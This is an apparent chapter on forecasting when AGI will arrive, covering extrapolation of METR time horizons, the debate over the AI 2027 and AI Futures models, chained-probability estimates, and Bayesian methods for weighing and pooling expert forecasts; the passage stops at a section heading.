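By 2025 forecasters could extrapolate from what AI systems had done instead of comparing computers with brains. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates the difficulty of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person. AI systems succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to each system's results to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. Cotra (2026), who had joined METR by then, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours.

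Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially. If they keep doubling every d months, the time until they reach a target is

t = d × log₂(target / current).

METR's lower bound for the horizon of the best system it measured in spring 2026 was 16 hours. If that is the current horizon and the target is 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 10.4, which takes 3.4 doublings. METR's data from January 2026 give a doubling time of 89 days if the trend line starts in 2024 and 196 days if it starts in 2019. Some later estimates are close to four months.

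| Doubling time | Time until a one-month horizon |
|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months |
| 4 months | 14 months |
| 196 days | 22 months |

Earlier estimates varied similarly with the years chosen. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 up to August, 185 for 2024 and 210 over the longer record.

The starting point is uncertain too, because METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. If the horizon doubles every four months, a one-month horizon is 20 months away from the bottom of that interval and five months away from the top. Cotra explains that METR has few very long tasks and often had to guess how long a person would need for them. Longer tasks also cost more to build and to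 time. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have more or less given up on measuring horizons by 2027, just when forecasters would most want to know whether growth was accelerating.

The formula gives a date for AGI only if someone can say which horizon counts as AGI. Kokotajlo was unsure whether automating a company's programming would require a one-month horizon, at 80% reliability, or a hundred-year one. Going from one month to a hundred years takes ten more doublings, which adds about three and a half years at four months per doubling.

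METR's tasks may also be unrepresentative, because a computer can mark their results right or wrong, which isn't true of much real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such extrapolations with data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work, where AI can complete only much shorter tasks. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied. On that evidence, AI could reach a one-month horizon on METR's tests well before it can do a month of ordinary research.

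### A curve that reaches infinity

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in that year. It came with two models of when a company would build a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task its best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler model extended METR's trend from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. It gave substantial weight to a curve on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

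4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years. titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, points out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that this happens whatever the starting horizon and target. Another critic ran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 billionths of a second, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, though the median was 2035. The result depends heavily on the 10%, since with 5% the curve would take seven and a half years to reach infinity. Yet the original simulations used 10% every time, as if it were known exactly.

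titotal also ran the model backward. It implied that AI research was moving 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while one of the forecasters believed that AI tools had sped up progress on algorithms by only 3% to 30%. For the second model, the team had fitted a curve to scores on a test of research engineering, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters chose themselves. And a graph they had circulated as an illustration of their forecast did not come from either model.

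titotal's most general objection concerns the choice of curve. METR then had only 11 data points. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and could hardly tell them apart over the period with data. By 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six different stories about the data, some of which set aside the earliest points, gave dates for a superhuman coder ranging from within a year to ten years away to never.

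The AI Futures Project accepts several of these points in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Fixing one programming error delayed the median forecast by nine months and made the model fit past research speeds much better. Together, the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic moved the simpler model's median, using Eli Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

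They agree that many curves fit the data, but they defend growth that is faster than exponential. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, so if such an AI is possible with finite computing power, the curve must eventually grow faster than an exponential. They also argue that long tasks share more skills than short ones do, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 years should be easier than going from one minute to two. These are reasons to expect the curve to steepen at some point, but not evidence that it was already steepening at 15 minutes or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

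The two sides also disagree about what to do with a flawed model. titotal thinks nobody should base life decisions on a model that has neither a strong theory nor a good fit to past data. Lifland replies that someone deciding whether to spend three years at law school has to assume something about AGI anyway, and that intuition with a model is better than intuition alone. *The practical value of flawed models*, by another commentator, praises titotal's technical work but finds the conclusions about how to use models overconfident. Lifland's reply is reasonable as long as people treat the model as an aid to judgement. But a reader who saw only the graphs could easily have thought that METR's data implied a date, when the date depended mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

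### The AI Futures Model

The group's next model, from December 2025, forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive. In a later update, the group defines this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The inputs include computing power, the number of researchers, the growth of METR's time horizon and the horizon an Automated Coder would need. In the model, better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI.

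After that point the model tracks "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Progress accelerates if this skill improves fast enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs, and without extra computing power or better programming, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the last. But successive doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations.

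With median inputs, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the *AI 2027* model to December 2031 in the new one. The AI Futures Project divides the five-year change roughly as follows.

| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the programming | 2 years later |
| New estimates of inputs, mainly the growth of time horizons | 1 year later |
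| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year later |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as people | 1 year later |

Most of the change came from rethinking how research works. New data on AI systems accounted for less of it.

In 2026 new evidence moved the forecasts the other way. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively, because METR had revised its measurements and new systems had continued the faster trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On the simple formula, that change alone removes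 1.6 doublings and makes the forecast about six months earlier.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a model with 8 adjustable numbers, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. The paper's author objects that changing one of those 33, which sets how quickly doublings of the time horizon get easier, can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

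Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, tried to depend less on time horizons by adding two other ways to estimate the date. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The calculation is

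5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21 months,

which gives May 2028 if we count from August 2026. If the current uplift were 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the wait would be about 45 months. The estimate of 2 draws partly on surveys of Anthropic's own staff, who probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be, because the methods share most of the model's equations and the same people chose the inputs. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have favored inputs that confirmed their views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

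The largest change of 2026 came in November, after METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities there were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human team without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect it in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress.

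METR's estimate covers a wide range. Research that would take 24 months at the old pace would take about 18 months at 1.3 times that pace, 12 at twice and 8 at three times. Outsiders also can't check how METR reached the estimate, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026). Anthropic said the material could help competitors.

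The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He made only minor changes to his forecast after METR's report, because he already believed the companies' statements about their own progress. Someone who had discounted those statements could reasonably make a large update after the same report.

### Multiplying the conditions

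Instead of simulating progress year by year, a forecaster can list everything that must happen before a given date and multiply the probabilities. The chain rule makes this exact:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁).

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders apply it to "transformative AGI" by 2043. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less and is already in use on a large scale. Each figure below applies only if the earlier conditions hold.

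| Condition, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| It costs less than $25 an hour to do a person's work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and electricity production grow massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
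| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote the essay for a contest whose panel members had given probabilities of about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043.

The cost of running AGI lowers the result more than any other factor. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that 2023 hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and will improve at most about 100-fold within 15 years. They still give this condition a 16% probability, rather than one close to zero, because AGI might need far more or far less computation than a brain. If the condition were certain, the final answer would rise to 2.5%. Kokotajlo has disputed a forecast by Sanders for assuming that running transformative AI would take 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ times as much computation as running GPT-4,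 which he thought was far too much.

A long chain is sensitive to small changes that affect every link.

| Probability of each of ten conditions | Probability of all ten |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

Few people can say whether their confidence in a future event is 80% or 90%, but multiplying ten probabilities of 90% gives about three times the result of multiplying ten of 80%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low number, and they discuss two ways this method could mislead.

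The chain might omit other ways to meet each condition. Suppose each condition could be met in two independent ways, each with a 60% chance of working, and the forecaster considered only one. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4², or 84%, so the chance of meeting all ten conditions rises from 0.6% to 17%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they chose general conditions that don't assume any particular algorithm or design. Their one firm assumption is that AGI by 2043 would almost certainly run on ordinary semiconductor chips. This is a good answer for the condition about algorithms, but a less convincing one for the condition about robots, since AI could transform the economy through office work and research alone. Their definition of AGI excludes that case, so someone who means purely cognitive AGI should drop the robot condition and any others that her definition doesn't require.

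The other danger is that people give each condition the probability it would have on its own. Suppose AGI is either easy or hard to build, with equal probability. In an easy world each of ten conditions has a 90% chance, and in a hard world 30%. Each condition considered alone has a 60% chance, and multiplying ten of these gives 0.6%. The true probability of all ten is

0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.3¹⁰ = 17%.

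After the first few conditions come true, the world is almost certainly an easy one, so the later conditions should have probabilities close to 90%. Giving them much lower probabilities is the same mistake as multiplying the likelihood ratios of several reports that share a source.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they did allow for this. For example, they assume that a world on the way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today's. They add that conditioning can also lower a probability, because governments are more likely to regulate AI that is about to take people's jobs, and a rival country is more likely to start a war over it. Their reply shows they understood the problem, but readers still have to judge whether 46% for chips and power is high enough given the earlier successes. In a world that already has AGI cheaper than human workers, investors would have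 an enormous incentive to fund more of it.

### When the model itself may be wrong

The AI Futures Model gives a range of dates because each simulation uses different values for its inputs. The range therefore shows how uncertain the date would be if the equations were right. A forecaster who has several models should combine them:

P(AGI by t) = Σ_i P(model i) × P(AGI by t | model i).

The variance of the date then has two parts, the average variance within the models and the variance between their means. Suppose one model centers on 2030 and another on 2040, each has a standard deviation of two years, and the forecaster trusts them equally. The total variance is 4 + 25 = 29, so the standard deviation is about 5.4 years, compared with two years for either model alone.

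The change between the AI Futures Project's models shows how large the second part can be. The *AI 2027* time-horizon model gave a 50% chance of a superhuman coder by its median date. Eight months later, the same group's new model gave a 9% chance by that same date.

Very small probabilities are especially fragile. Suppose someone accepts the chain that gives 0.4% for transformative AGI by 2043, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it has a serious flaw and that the right answer would then be 20%. Her probability should be

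0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.4%,

six times the original figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the chain is wrong.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project make adjustments of this kind by judgement. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead judged both figures too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%. He would have got about the same figures by giving the model 80% of the weight and the rest to unknown alternatives that averaged 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035.

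In December 2025 Lifland moved his median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, to allow for mistakes he hadn't found and a possible shortage of training data. (The project's next update gives his December median as early 2032.) He had similarly adjusted the *AI 2027* model's median from December 2028 to 2030, and thought that later work had proved him right. Kokotajlo kept the newer model's median but widened his range in both directions. By November 2026 both men expected AI to automate research sooner than they had a year before, so Lifland's correction for unknown errors had moved his forecast in the opposite direction from the later evidence.

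## Fourth view: treat expert opinion as evidence and weigh it

Someone who can't build a model of AI progress, or who distrusts the existing ones, can ask what well-informed people think. She doesn't need to follow their reasoning or see their data, but she has to decide how much their opinions should change her own. A Bayesian can treat an opinion much like a test result.

### What an expert's number tells a reader

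Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, presented what he regarded as the first fully Bayesian theory of how to use experts. The person making the decision sets down what she knows about the expert, then treats the expert's stated probability q as a piece of data:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(expert says q | H) / P(expert says q | not-H).

The update depends on how likely the expert was to say q if the outcome is coming and how likely if it isn't, so q itself is not a multiplier here. Suppose a reader thinks AGI by 2040 is 20% likely, and consider three people who might tell her it is 70% likely (all figures are illustrative).

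| Who says 70% | Chance of saying it, given H | Chance of saying it, given not-H | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher who changes her mind when the evidence changes | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 60% |
| An enthusiast who has said much the same for years | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 21% |
| An investor who gets excited at the peak of every boom | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 16% |

The investor's optimism slightly lowers the reader's probability, because she thinks that such excitement is more common before a disappointment.

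Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, point out that this treatment requires her to have opinions about every opinion she might hear, from everyone she might meet. Most people therefore take a shortcut, either adopting one expert's number or combining several with a formula.

### Deferring to one expert

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defines complete deference precisely. A person treats an advisor as an expert if, for any probability q the advisor might state,

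P(H | advisor says q) = q.

He treats his local weather forecaster this way. To defer to an expert who gives a probability of q, a reader needs a likelihood ratio equal to q/(1 − q) divided by the reader's prior odds. A reader who starts with a 20% chance of AGI by 2040 can defer only if they think the expert is 9.3 times as likely to say 70% if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't, and about a fifth as likely to say 5%.

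Deference also limits what she can believe before she hears the expert. Her probability must equal the average of the numbers she expects the expert to give. If she knows that people at AI companies usually say about 50%, she can't stay at 20% and claim she would defer to whichever of them she asked.

A weather forecaster can earn this trust with thousands of scored forecasts. No such record exists for AGI, so the reader would need another reason to believe that events an expert gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. For example, the expert might do well on short-term questions and reason in the same way about long-term ones. Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable even for the weather, because if his forecaster confidently predicted a rain of eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy.

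Elga also describes a weaker kind of deference, for a reader who trusts an expert's judgement but has information the expert lacks. She should adopt the probability the expert would give after learning it. His example is someone who has secretly been seeding the clouds and hears a forecast of a 5% chance of rain. The same method applies to old forecasts of AGI. If a researcher said 20% in 2023, and the reader thinks the results since then would have doubled the researcher's odds, she should adopt 33%.

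### When experts disagree

Elga's paper is best known for its account of disagreement between peers, meaning people who think each other equally likely to be right if they disagree. Two such friends watch a horse race, and each is confident that a different horse won. Elga argues that each should think the other equally likely to be right. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident in her own verdict whenever they disagreed. After many races, she could conclude that she was the better judge without ever checking a result, which Elga considers absurd.

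He calls this the equal weight view, though it doesn't always give both opinions equal weight. When someone disagrees with you, your probability of being right should equal the probability you would have given it before thinking the question through, allowing for the circumstances of the disagreement. If you work out that each diner owes $28 and your friend says $280, you can favor your own answer, because you would have said in advance that an answer that absurd was probably a mistake.

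Elga argues that people can hold this view without giving up most of their opinions on politics, even though intelligent friends disagree with them, because people in such disputes rarely count their opponents as peers. Suppose Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she has a reason, separate from her reasoning about abortion, to expect Beth to be wrong about abortion too.

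Disputes over AGI are similar. A researcher who expects larger models to be enough will probably disagree with a skeptic about what test scores measure, whether AI systems understand what they write, and how much AI already speeds up research. Each can judge the other wrong on all these points and therefore discount the other's forecast. Letting them do this seems too generous when nobody can settle the related questions either. The researcher has then concluded that she is the better judge by noting a series of disagreements and assuming she was right, which Elga found absurd in the horse race case.

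Others reject the equal weight view because it ignores how well each side has reasoned. Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, argues that the original evidence still counts after a disagreement, so someone who assessed it correctly need not change their view as much as someone who misread it. According to *More hope for conciliationism*, philosophers have responded largely negatively to views like Elga's. Kelly's alternative may suit a specialist, but a lay reader usually hasn't assessed the evidence herself. She is closer to a spectator who missed the race and has to decide between two witnesses using only what she knows about them apart from this dispute.

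### Four ways to combine two numbers

If she has no reason to prefer either witness, she can pool their probabilities, p₁ and p₂, which means combining them by a fixed formula. Let o₁ and o₂ be the corresponding odds.

| Rule | Formula | 70% and 70% | 30% and 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear average | p = (p₁ + p₂)/2 | 70% | 55% |
| Average of log-odds | o = (o₁ × o₂)^(1/2) | 70% | 57% |
| Average of log-odds, multiplied by 1.5 | o = (o₁ × o₂)^(3/4) | 78% | 60% |
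| Multiplying odds | o = o₁ × o₂ | 84% | 63% |

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each of several rules for combining experts' probabilities gives the correct probability. The linear average of two probabilities is correct when each applies to a different case and the cases are equally likely. Suppose one expert gives an 80% probability of AGI by 2040 without strict regulation, and another gives 30% with it. If strict regulation has a 50% chance, the probability of AGI by 2040 is 55%.

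Multiplying odds is correct when both experts started from 50%, responded correctly to their evidence, and have evidence that is independent given H and given not-H. If two such experts both report 70%, each has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7/3, so together they justify odds of 49 to 9, or 84%. If they relied on the same evidence, the probability stays at 70%. Easwaran and colleagues call the rule of multiplying odds Upco. They use "synergy" for a result higher than either expert's own probability, which an average can never produce.

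They also object that repeated averaging gives different results in different orders. If someone at 20% averages her view with a colleague's 60%, and then averages the result with another colleague's 90%, she ends at 65%. If she meets the colleagues in the other order, she ends at 57.5%. The result also depends on whether people average before or after updating on news. The average of 20% and 80% is 50%, and news that doubles the odds raises that to 67%. If both people update on the news first and then average, the result is 61%. Averaging log-odds instead gives 67% in both cases.

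Averaging log-odds gives more weight to very low probabilities than linear averaging does. If two experts say 10% and 0.1%, the linear average is about 5%, but averaging their log-odds gives about 1%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that averaging log-odds typically does better than linear averaging on real data. Tammet and colleagues show that it can also correct for overconfidence. If two experts have independent evidence that justifies 70% each, but both double their log-odds and say 84%, averaging their log-odds gives 84%, which is what their combined evidence justifies.

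These rules always agree on which side of 50% the combined forecast falls. Tammet and colleagues prove that the linear average, the average of log-odds and the product of odds all give a probability above 50% in exactly the same cases, when p₁ + p₂ is greater than 1. The probabilities themselves can still differ, which matters to someone who has to decide how much to spend.

### Moving the average away from 50%

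The rule in the third row of the table, called extremizing, multiplies the average log-odds by a factor greater than 1, which moves the pooled forecast toward 0 or 1. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), Satopää, Baron and colleagues developed a method of this kind with one adjustable number and tested it on forecasts from more than 1,300 people.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why extremizing helps. Someone whose true opinion is close to 100% can err much further downward than upward, so random errors pull a linear average toward the middle. Forecasters are also cautious because each knows only part of the available evidence, while the group as a whole knows more than any member. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves that when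 forecasters have different amounts of information, extremizing slightly is more likely to help than to hurt, though improvement is not guaranteed.

For AGI the choice of 50% as the center matters a great deal. Suppose two experts each started at 20%, found independent evidence that doubled the odds, and now say 33%. Their combined evidence multiplies the odds by four, so the answer is 50%. Simply multiplying their odds gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 20%, as if two discoveries in favor of AGI had cancelled out. The mistake is to count the low starting point twice. For a shared prior π, Tammet and colleagues give the corrected formula

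combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π.

Here the last factor is 4, which brings the answer back to 50%. Extremizing makes the same mistake because it lowers any forecast below 50%, even if every expert raised her estimate to reach it. A reader should push the pooled forecast away from the experts' starting point, which she can do only if she knows that starting point.

### Separate data about the same unknown

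Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024) show in *Updating on the evidence of others* that multiplying people's odds can fail even when they have no data in common. Suppose two people start out thinking every possible bias of a bent coin is equally plausible. Each separately tosses the coin eight times and gets six heads. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the count, so each person gives heads on the next toss a probability of 7/10. Together they have seen twelve heads in sixteen tosses, so the right answer is 13/18, or 72%, but multiplying their odds gives 84%.

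Multiplying would work if they reported how likely they thought each possible bias was. It fails when they report only a probability for the next toss. Their data are evidence about that toss only through the bias, so the two sets would be dependent even if we knew how the toss would land. The unknown pace of AI research may play the same role as the bias. Two experts could study that pace using separate data, both conclude that AGI by 2040 is 70% likely, and together justify a probability only slightly above 70%.

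Averaging has a problem of its own. Suppose a reader would defer to either of two experts alone, and plans to take the average if they differ. Let q and r be their numbers, and let E stand for her expected value. When she hears only q, her probability must be q, but it must also equal the average she expects to reach after hearing r. That requires E(r | q) = q, and by the same reasoning E(q | r) = r. It follows that E(qr) = E(q²) = E(r²), so

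E((q − r)²) = E(q²) − 2E(qr) + E(r²) = 0.

She must therefore be certain that the two experts' numbers will never differ. Pettigrew and Weisberg attribute this result to the statistician Philip Dawid and colleagues, and note that a similar result holds for every rule whose answer is always strictly between the two numbers. Multiplying the experts' odds and correcting for the prior avoids the problem. Most readers who average two experts also avoid it, because they don't fully defer to either.

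### A hundred experts who are worth three

Surveys of AI researchers collect hundreds or thousands of opinions, and these people read the same papers and look at the same graphs. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out in 1985 how much such overlap matters. Suppose n experts estimate a quantity, each expert's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their average is

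σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

The average of m independent experts would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

With r = 0.3, a hundred experts count as 100/30.7, or about 3.3, independent experts. Adding another 900 would barely increase this number, m, because it can never exceed 1/r.

If the experts' evidence follows the same normal-error model, m also gives the right amount of extremizing, because the group's likelihood ratio is the typical expert's ratio raised to the power m. For two experts at 70% who started from 50%, a correlation of 0.3 gives m = 1.54 and a pooled forecast of 79%. Fully shared evidence would give 70%, and independent evidence would give 84%. For a larger group, m depends almost entirely on the correlation r. Suppose a hundred experts all began at 20% and now say 33%.

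| Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent experts | Probability of AGI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 99% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 35% |

Nobody can measure r for AGI forecasts yet, because nobody has observed the errors. Agreement among the experts doesn't reveal r either, since they might agree because they are all right. A reader who takes the survey at face value and says 33% is assuming that the hundredth expert added no information to what the first had told her.

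The formula does help in deciding whom to ask next. Ten researchers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones, and adding ninety more like them would raise that only to 2.0. Adding one equally accurate economist whose errors are unrelated to theirs would instead raise it from 1.8 to 2.8.

### Weighting experts by how they do on test questions

Some pooling methods need a record of past performance. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) classify weighted averaging as one of these methods and simple averaging as one that doesn't need a record. The best-known way to create a record where none exists is the "classical model", which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for risk analysis and described in a 1991 book.

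Cooke gives the experts a set of test questions to which he knows the answers and they don't. For each quantity, an expert states a value that she thinks has a 5% chance of being too high, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. The true answers should then fall into the four resulting ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If the actual shares are sᵢ, the expected shares are pᵢ, and there are N questions, the mismatch is

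2N × Σᵢ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

Her calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. With twenty questions:

| Answers in each range, from lowest to highest | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 |

A second score is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration score falls below a cutoff. The final forecast is the weighted average of the experts' forecasts. The calibration scores in the table differ by factors of thousands, while the second score usually varies much less, so one or two experts often get most of the weight.

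The evidence favors performance weights over equal weights, but it is disputed. Abigail Colson and Cooke reported in 2017 that performance weights did better in 32 of 33 studies when they scored the forecasts on the same questions that had set the weights. Because that comparison is biased toward performance weights, they also set the weights with some questions and scored the forecasts on the rest. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33. Clemen had found no reliable advantage in an earlier test on 14 studies, but Cooke objected that Clemen's way of holding questions back was biased against performance weights. More generally, according to *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), the prevailing wisdom is that simple averages usually beat complex models, which need more data than human experts can normally supply.

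Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, included four questions that could test experts on AGI in a survey at three AI conferences in 2018. For example, they asked for the probability of two levels of self-driving car by the end of 2019 and 2021, and at one location whether OpenAI's system would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2. These questions are close to the subject, but four are too few. On Cooke's formula, an expert with one answer in each range scores 0.25 after four questions, and 0.0001 if the same pattern continues for twenty.

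An organizer could draw more test questions from the past, such as how much the cost of a given amount of computing fell in a certain decade, how a recent system scored on an unpublished test, or how long after the invention of the electric motor half of American factories used one. Each question tests only part of the knowledge needed to forecast AGI. An expert who predicts next year's test scores well may know nothing about how fast companies adopt new machines, so it would make sense to weight her opinion heavily on the first subject and lightly on the second. It is harder to establish whether success on these questions carries over to forecasts about 2040.

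### Who is an expert on AGI?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues discarded the answers of seven respondents who worked in jobs such as sales, human resources and journalism, and treated the rest as experts. The conference an expert had attended made a significant difference to every forecast. People at the meeting on human-level AI expected it sooner and were surer of the date than people at the two general conferences. They were also more likely to complete the survey when invited (51% compared with 38%). A survey's organizer can therefore move the median forecast by choosing where to recruit experts.

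If experts disagree this much, one can doubt whether any of them knows the answer. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) distinguishes a field's primary questions from secondary ones about things like the existing evidence and arguments. Widespread disagreement casts doubt on whether experts know the answers to the primary questions, but they can still know the answers to the secondary ones. An AI researcher may have no special knowledge of when AGI will arrive but still be an excellent guide to which test results are sound and which technical problems remain.

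Pettigrew and Weisberg draw a related distinction between *database* expertise, which is having more evidence, and *analyst* expertise, which is being better at interpreting it. Staff at AI laboratories have database expertise that nobody else has, because they see unpublished results and failed experiments. Trained forecasters, chosen for their scores on questions that resolve within a year or so, have shown analyst expertise on such questions, but they usually know less about AI. Academic AI researchers know the technical literature but, unlike economists, may never have studied how slowly companies adopt new technology.

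A reader can therefore ask laboratory staff what their systems can do, economists how long a capability takes to affect employment, and forecasters how to turn the answers into a probability. This works better than averaging everyone's date for AGI, partly because people may have different milestones in mind.

### Incentives and self-selection

People who know most about AI often have money or a reputation at stake. Suppose there is a probability b that a laboratory employee says 70% because it suits her company, whatever she believes. Otherwise she gives her honest opinion, which would be 70% with probability 0.6 if AGI is coming by 2040 and 0.1 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio for hearing 70% is

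(b + (1 − b) × 0.6)/(b + (1 − b) × 0.1).

A reader who starts at 20% should go to 60% if b is zero, 38% if b is 0.2, and 27% if b is 0.5, so a modest suspicion removes much of the opinion's value. But an opinion against the speaker's interest keeps its full weight. If the employee says 5%, which doesn't suit her company, the factor (1 − b) appears in both the top and the bottom of the ratio and cancels.

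It isn't always clear which way an expert's interests bias a forecast. A company raising money benefits if investors expect AGI soon, while one facing new regulation might prefer politicians to think it far off. An academic who makes a bold forecast may gain attention or lose colleagues' respect. A reader who can't tell the direction of the bias should treat the opinion as noisier and stay closer to her prior, without correcting for bias in either direction.

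Self-selection affects honest people too. Someone who thinks AGI is near has more reason to take a job building it, so laboratory staff would tend to give early dates even if they had learned nothing at work. It helps to ask how their opinions have changed. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that a listener who knows an expert's earlier probability can divide it out and recover the strength of the evidence the expert has seen since. If an employee gave AGI by 2040 a probability of 50% when she joined and gives it 70% now, her odds have risen by a factor of 2.3. A reader at 20% who hasn't already seen the same evidence should then move to 37%. If the employee joined at 80% and is now at 70%, her experience counts against AGI by 2040, and the reader should drop from 20% to 13%.

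This calculation gives no weight to the employee's original opinion. If the reader thinks that opinion came from good judgement and not just enthusiasm, she should give it some weight. People also remember their past opinions badly, so forecasts that employees wrote before they took the job are better evidence than their recollections.

### When a lay reader should depart from the pool

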